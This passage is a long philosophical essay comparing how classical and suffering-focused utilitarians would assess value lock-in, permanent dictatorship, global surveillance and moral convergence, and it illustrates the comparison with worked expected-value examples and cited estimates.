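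Some readers think it is a mistake to focus on rulers' minds. One argued in a comment on the essay that the Mongols and the European colonial powers killed so many people because they were much stronger than their victims, and that ideology was often just "the little guy riding on top of the elephant". On this view, preventing another Hitler would not prevent another Genghis Khan. Another reader, commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, cited the killing of between 500,000 and 1 million people in 1965–66, with Western encouragement, as an example of what people can do in the name of freedom and rational order.

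The reply to the first critic was that great imbalances of power can be peaceful. The United States was far stronger than any other country from about 1990 to 2015, and there were relatively few wars between states. On this view, the values of whoever has the power matter most. The critic answered that values drift, so a benevolent power is safe only if others can keep it in check.

For lock-in, the critic has the better argument. Twenty-five peaceful years are little evidence of what an unchecked power would do over a million, and nobody can test a ruler's values well enough to rely on them for that long. But if the checks on power fail, it would still matter enormously whether the winner was a sadist or a pragmatic conqueror who might be open to compromise. Spreading power out makes a lock-in less likely, and keeping malevolent or fanatical people away from power makes it less terrible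 if it happens. Courts, elections and a free press do some of both.

### How likely is it?

Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He repeated the figure on Econlib in 2008. He also gave estimates for particular circumstances:

| If this happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No further information | 5% |
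| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 250, so Caplan's worry is almost entirely about political unification. His estimates also imply at most a 20 per cent chance of a single world state, since a higher chance would push the total above 5 per cent.

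The estimate is 18 years old, and Caplan admits that it involves a lot of guessing. It rests partly on his belief that no country could use a breakthrough to take over the world. Anyone who finds the AI scenarios plausible should therefore probably raise the estimate, and should expect the danger much sooner than a thousand years from now. But a regime could last a thousand years and still fall far short of the millions of years that would make it a lock-in. The estimate also leaves out small groups that lock in their values without totalitarian methods.

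Caplan fears that exaggerated worries about other catastrophes will persuade countries to form a world government to prevent them, and that this government will then decay into totalitarianism. No free country would be left to show its subjects, or its own officials, that life could be better. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one. Caplan replies that any world government will begin as a democracy, and that the danger is that it will later become totalitarian.

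When Caplan summarised the chapter on Econlib in 2005, two readers disagreed along much the same lines. One thought that a carefully planned world constitution would be safer than an empire that emerged by accident, because it would divide power and leave a would-be despot with no foreign enemy to blame. The other replied that governments routinely ignore constitutional limits, and would do so even more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. AI could make such limits much harder to ignore, but people who later found a mistake in the constitution might then be unable to correct it.

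## Whether both views rank a permanent dictatorship among the worst outcomes

The word "dictatorship" describes who holds power but not what they do with it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that a dictator with lasting control of the world could make the future anything from maximally bad to maximally good. Classical and suffering-focused utilitarians both tend to dread permanent dictatorship, but for different reasons, so they may disagree about particular regimes.

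### What each view has to fear

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes Toby Ord's distinction between a dark age and an existential catastrophe. A dark age may be terrible, but humanity still has all its opportunities afterward, while an existential catastrophe closes off almost all of them, even if the regime responsible eventually falls.

This distinction matters greatly to a classical utilitarian. Take the vast future from the first section, in which 99 per cent of 10^20 people are happy and the rest have terrible lives, and suppose a regime confines humanity to Earth, where ten billion people are born each century and all of them are miserable. If the regime falls after a thousand years and the vast future follows, it has caused 10^11 miserable lives, a loss of about a billionth of what that future is worth. If it lasts a million years and the vast future never happens,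 there are 10^14 miserable lives, but these make up only about a millionth of the total loss, nearly all of which is happiness that never existed. A classical utilitarian should therefore be almost as appalled by a mild regime that never leaves Earth as by a brutal one.

A regime could also expand beyond Earth and still waste the future. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics' preferences as "fussy" because fanatics may regard almost every possible world as immoral, including worlds full of flourishing people.

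Suffering-focused people worry mainly about what a regime would do to its victims. Sotala and Gloor note that many societies have treated cruelty as entertainment, as the Romans did with gladiators, and that people today still want criminals to suffer. With better technology, a regime could keep prisoners alive indefinitely to torture them, or fill vast games with sentient characters who exist only to be hurt.

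The essay on fanaticism reports a survey of 1,084 people that suggests the wish to punish is common. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent of respondents agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever, chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 per cent gave all three answers. The national samples were small, and respondents faced no consequences for giving a harsh answer to a hypothetical question. But in a permanent dictatorship, one ruler who sincerely held these views could impose such punishment, and 1 per cent of 10^20 people is 10^18, as many as have terrible lives in the vast future.

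Other victims might suffer through neglect. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a powerful AI system might build worker minds that feel pain, because pain guides behaviour efficiently. If its makers had taught it to care only about humans, it would have no reason to stop. Nobody knows how simple a mind can be and still suffer, so the number of victims could be enormous or zero.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that oppressed groups won much of past moral progress through protest, strikes and persuasion. Chickens cannot do this, and neither could a digital mind designed to be unable to complain. Other people can speak up for them in a free society, but nobody could under a dictator.

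### A sadistic ruler who can settle space

Althaus and Baumann describe permanent global rule by a malevolent dictator as both an existential risk and an s-risk, since it would prevent a better future and leave nobody to restrain the dictator's sadism. Suppose such a ruler fills the galaxy with 10^20 minds, half with terrible lives and half with neutral ones. That is fifty times as many terrible lives as in the vast future, with no happiness to offset them. Classical, negative-leaning, lexical-threshold and pure negative utilitarians would all rank this outcome below the vast future, the quiet future on one planet, and an empty universe.

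The ruler would also remove one of the classical utilitarian's main reasons for optimism. Carl Shulman, whom Sotala and Gloor cite, argues that advanced civilisations may devote some of their resources to producing as much pleasure or suffering as possible per unit of energy. If slightly more of them want pleasure, total pleasure could exceed total suffering. But the argument depends on there being many independent groups, and it fails if a single ruler without compassion prevents anyone from creating that pleasure.

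Some people who give suffering no special weight might be even more alarmed by a permanent dictatorship. Many people feel that a happy world ten times as large would not be ten times as good, but Forethought finds it plausible that a hell ten times as large would be ten times as bad. Suppose no future can be much better than a happy society of a hundred billion people, but bad futures can get worse without limit. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, so the worst future could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best one is good. Even a tiny chance of a cruel empire would then outweigh every good future combined. A classical utilitarian would reject the limit on good futures, but people can reach this suffering-focused conclusion from ordinary intuitions about utopia.

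Althaus suggests in *David Althaus's Shortform* that, on a naive extrapolation, a coalition of autocracies might control 20 to 25 per cent of humanity's future. He is unsure how much suffering this would cause, but thinks it might be fairly little because most people in China, for example, probably live fairly well. For a classical utilitarian, losing a quarter of the future would be terrible, but three quarters would remain. Someone focused on suffering would care more about what the autocracies do with their share than about its size, because a sadist, who would be much crueler than most autocrats, could cause an s-risk with even 1 per cent of the galaxy.

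### A harsh regime on Earth or a free civilisation in space

The agreement is weaker if the dictatorship stays small. Suppose a harsh regime rules Earth for a million years, and one in ten of its 10^14 subjects has a terrible life, for a total of 10^13, while the rest have neutral lives. The alternative is a free civilisation that settles the galaxy and produces the vast future, with 10^18 terrible lives as a side effect of its growth.

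A classical utilitarian would choose freedom, but a strict suffering-minimiser would choose the regime because it causes a hundred thousand times less suffering. A negative-leaning utilitarian would also choose freedom if they gave suffering a weight of up to about 99, as in the comparison with the quiet future.

A free civilisation could well spread suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that technology has enabled massive increases in suffering on Earth, even though it has plausibly improved the average human life. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year, many of them in democracies.

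But people do not keep chickens in cages because they enjoy the chickens' pain. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument that because people are "not evil, just lazy", cheap cell-grown meat could end factory farming, much as machines reduced the demand for slaves. A sadist or a fanatic would still want victims, however cheap the alternatives. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* therefore predicts that intentional harm will become more important as people gain control over everything else. If so, the example probably overstates the suffering that a free civilisation would cause in the long run. That civilisation would still have to avoid 99.999 per cent of the suffering in the example to cause as little as the regime on Earth.

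The suffering-minimiser's choice also depends on the regime staying on Earth. If it had more than a 2 per cent chance of becoming the sadistic empire described above, the free civilisation would cause less suffering on average. A ruler with no rivals or critics could change policy quickly.

### Contented subjects

In Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill thinks that a dictator after AGI is much more likely to rule people designed to love the regime than people who secretly hate it. Neither kind of utilitarian values freedom for its own sake, so both have to ask how the subjects feel.

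Suppose a permanent dictator rules 10^20 subjects who never suffer and are mildly content, each with a life worth +0.1. A classical utilitarian would value this world at 10^19, about a tenth of the vast future. They would regret the missing happiness, but would have no regrets if the ruler made everyone ecstatic. A pure negative utilitarian would consider the mildly contented world perfect, as would someone who thinks of happiness as the absence of suffering, since on that view, as Sotala and Gloor explain, tranquillity lacks nothing. The suffering-focused side might therefore prefer this dictatorship to almost any free society, while the classical utilitarian would object to it. People who believe in a right to autonomy would probably object more strongly than either.

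In practice, it would be hard to know whether the subjects were content. A dictator needs subjects who obey, and it may be easier to build minds that never complain than minds that never suffer. Sotala and Gloor give a reason to expect that minds that never complain could still suffer. Psychologists have suggested that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing from danger, while positive emotions encourage people to play, explore and build skills and friendships. A ruler who wants reliable workers might therefore have more use for negative emotions than positive ones. This is speculative, since digital minds may not work like ours. But if there were a 1 per cent chance that all 10^20 silent subjects had terrible lives, the expected number of such lives would be 10^18, the same as in the vast future.

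### A well-meaning dictator

*Convergence and Compromise* mentions that a surprising number of draft readers thought even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. They expected that, under good conditions, the dictator would work out what is valuable, come to want it, and largely achieve it.

One argument is that a dictator who was wealthy enough would spend most of that wealth on doing good, because selfish desires are easy to satisfy, while there is always more good to do. Suppose a ruler gets 1,000 × ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x star systems on luxuries, and only 0.001 units from each system spent on doing good. Spending another system on luxuries adds about 1,000/x units, which falls below 0.001 once x exceeds a million. A ruler with 10^22 systems would therefore devote all but a million of them to doing good, despite caring about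 it very little.

Forethought finds this unconvincing. Some selfish desires have no limit, such as a collector's wish to own as many galaxies as possible. A ruler with mistaken moral aims might spend the resources on endless temples to a favourite god. A ruler might also be committed to particular things they think are good, rather than to doing whatever is good. Such a ruler would not change course after learning that something else was better, and might refuse to hear moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

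A classical utilitarian might still favour a permanent dictatorship if the ruler had some chance of producing a near-best future. MacAskill estimates in *Convergence and Compromise* that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is only 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. A ruler with a one in five chance of producing a near-best future would offer a higher expected value if failure were worth nothing. But if each failure were a fifth as bad as the best future is good, the expected value would be only 4 per cent of the best future's. The case for dictatorship therefore depends on the ruler's failures being harmless, which is hard to guarantee when nobody can remove the ruler.

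A suffering-focused person judging a permanent dictatorship has to consider what the ruler would conclude after reflection. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligent AI that is a classical utilitarian and believes, based on a calculation by Bostrom, that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. It might settle space with robots that suffer if designing painless ones would take longer. A well-meaning dictator with the same beliefs could do the same.

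A good ruler might also give up power. Althaus and Baumann mention Juan Carlos I, who inherited Franco's position and helped make Spain a democracy. If a dictator did this in time, the result would be a temporary dark age at worst, and most classical utilitarians would be relieved. A strict suffering-minimiser might not be if the ruler had been gentle and had kept humanity on Earth, because the free civilisation that followed might expand into space and create more suffering.

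### A world government that prevents extinction

*Beyond Existential Risk* includes an example called Strong World Government. Small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments are deciding whether to unite. Uniting would cut the risk of extinction from these weapons this century from 1 per cent to 0 per cent. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future 5 per cent less valuable at all times.

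Let the future be worth 100 if humanity survives without the world government, and 0 if humanity dies out. For a classical utilitarian, refusing to unite is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99, and uniting is worth 95, because the lower risk of extinction adds 1 and the worse future subtracts 5. Uniting would be worthwhile only if it removed an extinction risk above 5 per cent.

Forethought uses the example against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Following Maxipok here would mean choosing the world government, even though it makes the future worse on average. The example shows that Maxipok can lead to the worse choice, but the numbers are assumed, and nobody knows how to estimate a 5 per cent loss over millions of years.

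A suffering-minimiser cannot use these numbers at all, because "5 per cent less valuable" does not specify how much suffering there is. Suppose the 100 consists of 120 units of happiness minus 20 of suffering. Without the government, expected suffering is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, if extinction leaves the universe empty. The government could reduce the total from 100 to 95 in several ways:

| Effect of the government | Happiness | Suffering | Classical utilitarian (99 without it) | Suffering-minimiser (−19.8 without it) |
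|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less happiness | 115 | 20 | 95, oppose | −20, oppose |
| A smaller, calmer civilisation | 110 | 15 | 95, oppose | −15, support |
| More repression | 120 | 25 | 95, oppose | −25, oppose |

The classical utilitarian opposes the government in every row. The suffering-minimiser narrowly opposes it in the first row, only because more people survive to suffer, and supports it in the second. In the third row, both oppose it because it is repressive. They therefore need to know how the government would make the future worse before they can agree about it.

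### Surveillance in a vulnerable world

A 1 per cent estimate of extinction risk may be too low. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* examines Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", under which continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better governed. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

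Suppose a new weapon lets one person devastate civilisation, and one person in a million, or about 8,000 people, wants to. If each has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding in a given year, about eight will succeed each year. Police who stopped 99.9 per cent of these attacks would still leave a 55 per cent chance of devastation within a century. Bostrom therefore considers monitoring everyone in real time and creating a global authority to make every country take part. He does not conclude that the world should do this, and he accepts that a harmful ideology could capture such an authority and end political progress. But a dangerous discovery might leave only days to react, so governments might have to build the system in advance, which would leave it ready for a future tyrant to use.

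*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we need not assume technology will keep advancing. The first point helps only if the number of such people is extremely small, because in the example, 80 of them would create about an 8 per cent chance of devastation each year without policing. The second is more promising, though slowing dangerous research everywhere would also require considerable global authority.

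Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people can avoid inventing those that could destroy civilisation. He also suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of would-be destroyers. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens. But if Ćirković is right, surveillance that slid into totalitarianism could create more would-be destroyers, which would seem to justify more surveillance. However, Bostrom guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the risk from such weapons by only 5 to 10 per cent, in which case a moderate increase might not raise it much. The worry is still reasonable, though Ćirković accepts that an unlucky world might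 need the surveillance anyway. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether the extra safety is worth the risk to political freedom.

The two camps should weigh that risk differently. Suppose surveillance reduces the chance of extinction from 20 per cent to zero and otherwise makes the future 5 per cent less valuable. If extinction is worth 0 and survival without surveillance is worth 100, a classical utilitarian expects a value of 95 with surveillance and 80 without it. If surveillance might also lead to a permanent tyranny worth −100, they should reject it only when the chance of that is above about 8 per cent. A strict suffering-minimiser gains nothing from the lower risk of extinction itself, so a much smaller chance of tyranny could be enough to make them reject surveillance. But they might still want it if anyone with a powerful computer could torture digital minds in private, because only an inspector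 could stop that.

### What the two views share

The regimes above differ in four features that the word "dictatorship" runs together.

| Feature of the regime | Classical utilitarian | Strict suffering-minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | Bad, but a small part of the loss if the regime stays on Earth | The main objection |
| Expansion | Good if lives are happy on balance, terrible if not | Bad if it brings any extra suffering |
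| Permanence | Turns a dark age into the loss of almost everything | Bad if the regime is cruel, welcome if it prevents worse |
| Closed debate | Stops people from finding out that life could be much better | Hides victims and stops anyone from helping them |

Both views rank a cruel, expansionist and permanent regime among the worst possible outcomes, however much weight they give to suffering. Neither objects to one-person rule in itself. Milder suffering-focused utilitarians will often join classical utilitarians in opposing a harsh regime that stays on Earth, but strict suffering-focused utilitarians may not.

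Of all a dictatorship's features, the suppression of debate troubles both camps across the widest range of regimes, because each camp accepts a dictatorship only if certain facts hold. The classical utilitarian needs the subjects to be very happy and very numerous, and the suffering-minimiser needs them not to suffer. If nobody may investigate or complain, neither camp can find out whether its condition is met, and the ruler may not know either.

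## Where moral reflection would lead

Delaying lock-in gives people time to find their mistakes, but reflection changes their values as well as their beliefs. Whether a classical or suffering-focused utilitarian gains from waiting therefore depends on how other people's values would change in the meantime.

In the earlier example, a civilisation is deciding whether to settle space, and later choosers learn whether expansion would go well or badly. Classical utilitarians would expand only if it would go well, and suffering-minimisers would never expand. People who care about neither happiness nor suffering would expand either way, for the wealth. Suppose an early lock-in, before anyone knows how expansion would go, is equally likely to lead to expansion or a permanent ban.

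| Who decides | Value to the classical utilitarian | Value to the suffering-minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever wins an early lock-in | 12.5 | −22.5 |
| After a delay, classical utilitarians or indifferent people, with even odds | 32.5 | −27.5 |
| After a delay, any of the three groups, with equal odds | 21.7 | −18.3 |
| After a delay, suffering-minimisers | 0 | 0 |

Both camps gain from waiting only if classical utilitarians, suffering-minimisers and people who are indifferent are equally likely to decide the outcome. The early lock-in would be better for the suffering-minimiser if reflection makes people classical utilitarians or leaves them indifferent, and better for the classical utilitarian if it makes everyone a suffering-minimiser.

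### What moral convergence would require

Moral convergence happens when different people reach the same moral view after reflecting under good conditions. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss a demanding version called WAM-convergence, for "widespread, accurate, and motivational". It requires most people with power to understand accurately what makes the future good and to be significantly motivated by that understanding. Conditions are good only if there are no obstacles such as an early lock-in that would put the best futures out of reach whatever people wanted.

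Classical and negative utilitarians would both oppose early lock-in if each group expected moral reflection to eventually bring everyone to its own view. Their predictions could not both be right, but both groups would have a reason to wait.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think WAM-convergence is unlikely. They believe only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so people would have to agree on details as well as broad aims.

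Almost everyone already agrees that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and many moral disputes, such as the one over euthanasia, are partly about consequences. But health is useful on almost any theory of what makes a life go well, so someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support hospitals. With far more powerful technology, the first might want to put everyone into a uniform state of bliss with few desires left, and the second might see little value in that. Suffering-focused and classical utilitarians could come to disagree in the same way. They can work together on painful diseases and factory farms for a long time, but they will disagree once the choice is between a future with vast numbers of beings and one with few or none.

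Social pressure also makes people look more alike than they are. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government pressed the Church to stop. In 1890 the Church's president reported a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If a technology let groups live apart and defend themselves easily, some of this pressure would disappear.

People have not reflected very much so far, and Forethought argues that more reflection might increase disagreement, especially if people can redesign their own minds and consult AI advisers with different training. It compares reflection to two people walking from the same place. If each walks 10 metres, they cannot end up more than 20 metres apart, but if each walks 100 miles, they could end up 200 miles apart.

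### Whether past moral change was progress

History seems to give more reason for hope. Over the past few centuries, most countries have abolished slavery, and attitudes to women, civil rights and democracy have changed greatly. The World Values Survey, which has polled people in many countries since 1981, finds that as societies grow richer, their people tend to become more secular and to care more about self-expression and less about survival.

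People with modern values will tend to think that history has been moving in the right direction. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China, and more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case the trend may not survive once AI makes human labour economically worthless. Karnofsky writes on his blog, Cold Takes, that he hopes to anticipate future moral progress, but he accepts that this will not interest readers who see the growing acceptance of homosexuality as a random change.

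Values may not be converging now. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed survey data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that values had moved apart worldwide, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest. Neighbouring countries, however, had become more alike. Most people answer such surveys without much moral reflection, so the finding doesn't show where reflection would lead, but it weakens the argument that the world is already well on its way to agreement.

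The two camps would also assess the past differently. Forethought estimates that the United States would now have more than a billion people if American women had kept having at least four children each on average. A classical utilitarian might regard the change to smaller families as an enormous loss of happiness. A pure negative utilitarian would not regret it and might even be relieved.

Both camps would consider the growth of factory farming a moral disaster. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that meat consumption per person has risen for more than 50 years, but they still think animal farming will more likely than not decline substantially or end, partly because moral concern is spreading. They may be right, but the number of suffering animals grew enormously over a century in which more people came to care about animals. A suffering-focused person therefore has to predict what people will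 do as well as what they will believe.

### Moral realism and anti-realism

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny this. Of the roughly 1,800 academic philosophers who answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. They were far more divided about which moral theory is right. About 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, 32 per cent deontology, which emphasises duties and rules, and 37 per cent virtue ethics. Philosophers have not reached agreement after centuries of reflection, though future people might reflect for much longer and with better minds.

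If realism is true, people from very different starting points might gradually converge on the moral truth. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that it would strike most people as strange, so people might learn the truth and not act on it. Internalist philosophers think that nobody can sincerely believe an act is wrong without being at least somewhat averse to it. If they are right, people who like their lives as they are have a reason not to find out what morality requires. Externalists think that people can believe an act is wrong without being at all averse to it. If they are right, everyone might know the moral truth and ignore it, just as many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't.

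Anti-realism makes it easier for people to be motivated to pursue the better outcome, but harder for them to agree on what it is. On a simple subjectivist view, the better outcome for you is the one you prefer, and on more sophisticated versions it is the one you would prefer after ideal reflection. Either way, it is always close to what you want, but other people want different things, and there is no independent fact for everyone to converge on.

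Even if two anti-realists both become classical utilitarians, they still have to agree on which physical structures are conscious, which experiences are best, and how to produce as much of them as possible. Some candidates for the best experiences will be ones that nobody has ever had. If the two differ slightly, each might fill a galaxy with something the other considers nearly worthless. People also have to choose how to reflect, such as how much weight to give intuition relative to simplicity, and different choices may lead to different conclusions.

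This failure to agree would probably be worse by a classical utilitarian's standards than by a suffering-minimiser's. A future can miss the greatest possible happiness in countless ways, whereas for a pure negative utilitarian any future without suffering is perfect. Suffering-minimisers need other people to agree only on what to avoid. Even so, people could disagree about whether insects or simple computer programs can suffer, and a threshold view requires specifying exactly how bad the suffering must be.

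Many people think humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems. Forethought finds this middle position less plausible than either extreme. Shared human nature seems too weak to settle such fine details, so convergence would need another cause, such as very strong arguments or something in the experiences themselves. For instance, a good experience might incline whoever has it to believe that it is good. Whatever made humans converge would probably affect other minds too.

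MacAskill draws on these arguments to estimate that the future, if humanity survives, will achieve only 5 to 10 per cent of its potential value in expectation. His estimate in *What We Owe the Future* was less than 1 per cent. He raised it to nearly 10 per cent because of the arguments for convergence and bargaining, then lowered it slightly after a closer analysis. He and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a mostly great future is for some people to converge on the right view and bargain with the rest.

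Delay can still be worthwhile for a classical utilitarian even though the estimate is low. If early lock-in would achieve 1 per cent of the future's potential and an open future 5 per cent, waiting is worth five times as much. The estimate is of little use to a suffering-minimiser because it gives no separate figure for suffering.

### The case for optimism

Superintelligent AI might resolve moral disagreements that philosophers have not. Bostrom has suggested that the human brain is so badly suited to philosophy that even our most celebrated thinkers can barely do it. AI advisers could correct factual errors and point out bad reasoning, and if those cause most moral disagreement, people's views might converge.

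Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that AI will probably reason about ethics better than any human, but they doubt that people would follow its advice. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry out their plans, not whether their values are wrong. Similarly, suppose you are about to buy your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after countless years of reflection you would want to spend the money on strangers instead. Most people would still buy the present. Arguments that would persuade you after a million years might not persuade you in an afternoon, just as it would be hard to convince a Sumerian priest that online privacy matters.

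Some people think humanity's values will be good enough without anyone's help. In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) doubts that altruists should try to change society's long-term values, mainly because he thinks success would not be very desirable. He estimates that persuading another 10 per cent of the world to share his values would make the future less than 1 per cent better through its effect on far-future values. This estimate makes most sense if other people's values would turn out nearly as good as his, or if present changes would mostly fade.

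Christiano also argues that spreading values is often a zero-sum game, because other groups will respond by spreading opposing values. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Baumann replies that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites. For example, nobody wants to minimize total welfare. People who give reasons for their values also help others reflect, which is good for almost everyone.

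Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a related argument for optimism. They compare what future people will want for others with what we would want after ideal reflection. Future people might want the same things, the exact opposite, or things we neither like nor dislike. If they reflect carefully, their aims should overlap with ours. If their values drift at random, the overlap may vanish, but they are very unlikely to end up wanting the exact opposite, because there are so many other things to want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore assumed that aims we would endorse would get far more resources than opposed ones when they estimated how much suffering our descendants would relieve.

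Classical utilitarians and suffering-minimisers would disagree about how bad a future shaped by values merely different from ours would be. Classical utilitarians would consider a galaxy filled with nothing but libraries a waste, while suffering-minimisers would consider it harmless. The same is true of a galaxy filled with Bostrom's unconscious digital minds.

Indifferent people can cause terrible suffering as a side effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that the effects on sentient "tools", such as farm animals or digital workers, would average out to zero if their owners did not care about them. A reader of their essay objected that people's indifference to chickens has led to crowded cages, disease and chronic pain, because breeders selected for productivity. Brauner and Grosse-Holz replied that we know very little about how people will make and use such tools in the far future. But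 the treatment of chickens is our best evidence so far, and it counts against assuming the effects would average out to zero.

Two months before Christiano's post, on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik rejected the idea that our descendants will discover the right values. Organisms have to become more intelligent to survive because they all deal with the same real world, but Tomasik saw no similar pressure towards any particular values. He compared ethics to fashion and music, which keep changing without getting closer to a truth. He guessed that even among rational post-humans, fewer than 10 per cent would want to fill the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. So classical utilitarians, too, should not count on reflection to give them what they want.

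Tomasik at first resisted Christiano's arguments but later partly accepted them. In a note added to the essay, he says that compromise is more valuable than he had realised, and that purely promoting one's own values wastes resources that could go to projects that benefit both sides. But he thinks everyone should welcome arguments and thought experiments that help people discover what they really care about. This concession is about strategy, and in the note he does not take back the claim that nothing steers values in the right direction.

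### Whether reflection would favour suffering-focused views

Some careful thinkers, including the philosopher Karl Popper, have found the appeal to urgency convincing. *Compassionate Principlism*, an article on medical ethics, quotes Popper but acknowledges that the asymmetry between suffering and happiness is controversial. Other eminent thinkers have been classical utilitarians.

Most people seem to have a mild version of the same intuition. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) ran nine experiments in which 5,776 people judged imaginary populations of happy and unhappy individuals. Participants thought a population needs more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. They also thought it bad to create unhappy people and good to create happy ones, whereas some suffering-focused people consider creating happy people morally neutral.

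An asymmetry of this size may make little difference to how someone judges the long-term future. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* proposes comparing how much good you think it takes to outweigh a given amount of bad with how much bad you expect for each unit of good. The future is worth having if the product of these two ratios is less than 1. For the vast future, with its 99 happy lives to every terrible one, someone who thinks it takes two happy lives to outweigh a terrible one gets 2/99, or about 0.02, and would side firmly with the classical utilitarian.

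The mild asymmetry could matter more if the future has a worse mixture of lives. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies it to people's ratings of their own lives in the *World Happiness Report* and finds that the total for today's world is negative. That result depends on which rating counts as a neutral life, which is very hard to determine. The total also leaves out animals, who would probably make it worse.

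Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that people's intuitions support giving priority to preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings. One reason is that people may be more sensitive to numbers when the beings are miserable than when they are happy. If so, they would give more weight to suffering in larger populations, and a survey about small populations would underestimate how much they would fear a galaxy full of miserable beings.

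Nobody has asked what people would think after years of reflection, but experiments by Caviola and colleagues provide a hint. Participants cared about a population's average welfare as well as its total. Some even preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if the added people suffered less than everyone else, because that raised the average. When participants were prompted to reflect, their preference for the better total grew stronger. Both utilitarian camps add up welfare across individuals, so both can find some encouragement in this result, though a brief prompt is very different from a long reflection.

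Reflection might also weaken the asymmetry between suffering and happiness. Evolution may have made the worst pain much more intense than the best pleasure, since an injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing while one missed meal rarely does. If people could experience happiness as intense as their worst suffering, they might accept one second of agony in exchange for two seconds of that happiness. A suffering-focused person could answer that a drug might also make people accept agony in exchange for paperclips, and that this would not be evidence that paperclips are valuable. The cases differ somewhat because the drug would directly change what people want, while the new happiness would give them an experience to judge, although an overwhelming experience can also distort people's judgement.

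Values change through competition as well as reflection, and competition might select against concern for suffering. Jim Buhler imagines two groups competing to settle space. One values pleasure and has nothing it wants to avoid. The other also wants to avoid suffering, so it has to take time to prevent wars and check whether its machines can suffer. The first group can skip this work, so it expands faster. Buhler therefore expects that, other things being equal, the civilisations that claim the most space will care relatively little about suffering.

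How much the careful group would lose depends on the kind of growth. If both groups start at the same time, far apart, and caution makes the careful group spread 10 per cent more slowly in every direction, it will still have claimed about 42 per cent of the space by the time the two groups have filled it. But if they start equally wealthy and caution lowers the careful group's annual growth from 3 per cent to 2.5 per cent, the other group will be about 130 times richer after a thousand years.

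The careful group could try to expand now and do its moral thinking later. Buhler replies that preventing some harms cannot wait, because a group has to plan how to avoid wars before it meets its rivals, and any minds it uses during the expansion may already be suffering. He is very uncertain how strong this selection effect is compared with others. Some selection also favours altruism. Forethought notes that people who care about the far future may save more and so come to own more of the world's wealth, though patient people can also be selfish or badly mistaken.

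If Buhler is right, a suffering-focused person should distinguish between kinds of delay. If groups race for territory during the delay, the future could go to people who care less about suffering than people do now, even if honest reflection would have made them care more.

However, suffering-focused people may not need to persuade most people. Baumann argues that even a little concern for suffering could do a lot to reduce it. Societies that care only slightly about farm animals still require stunning before slaughter, which prevents a good deal of suffering at low cost. A small minority might secure similar protections for digital minds if these were cheap. But the concern would have to extend to all sentient beings, and most people today care about dogs while doing nothing for pigs.

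### When reflection leads away from your own view

Suppose most people reject your moral view after long and careful reflection. A moral realist can treat this as evidence against the view. Say you were 80 per cent confident in a suffering-focused view, and you think reflection leads most people to the correct view 70 per cent of the time. If they reject yours, your confidence should fall to 63 per cent. If reflection gets it right 95 per cent of the time, your confidence should fall to 17 per cent. If reflection is no better than a coin toss, your confidence should stay at 80 per cent.

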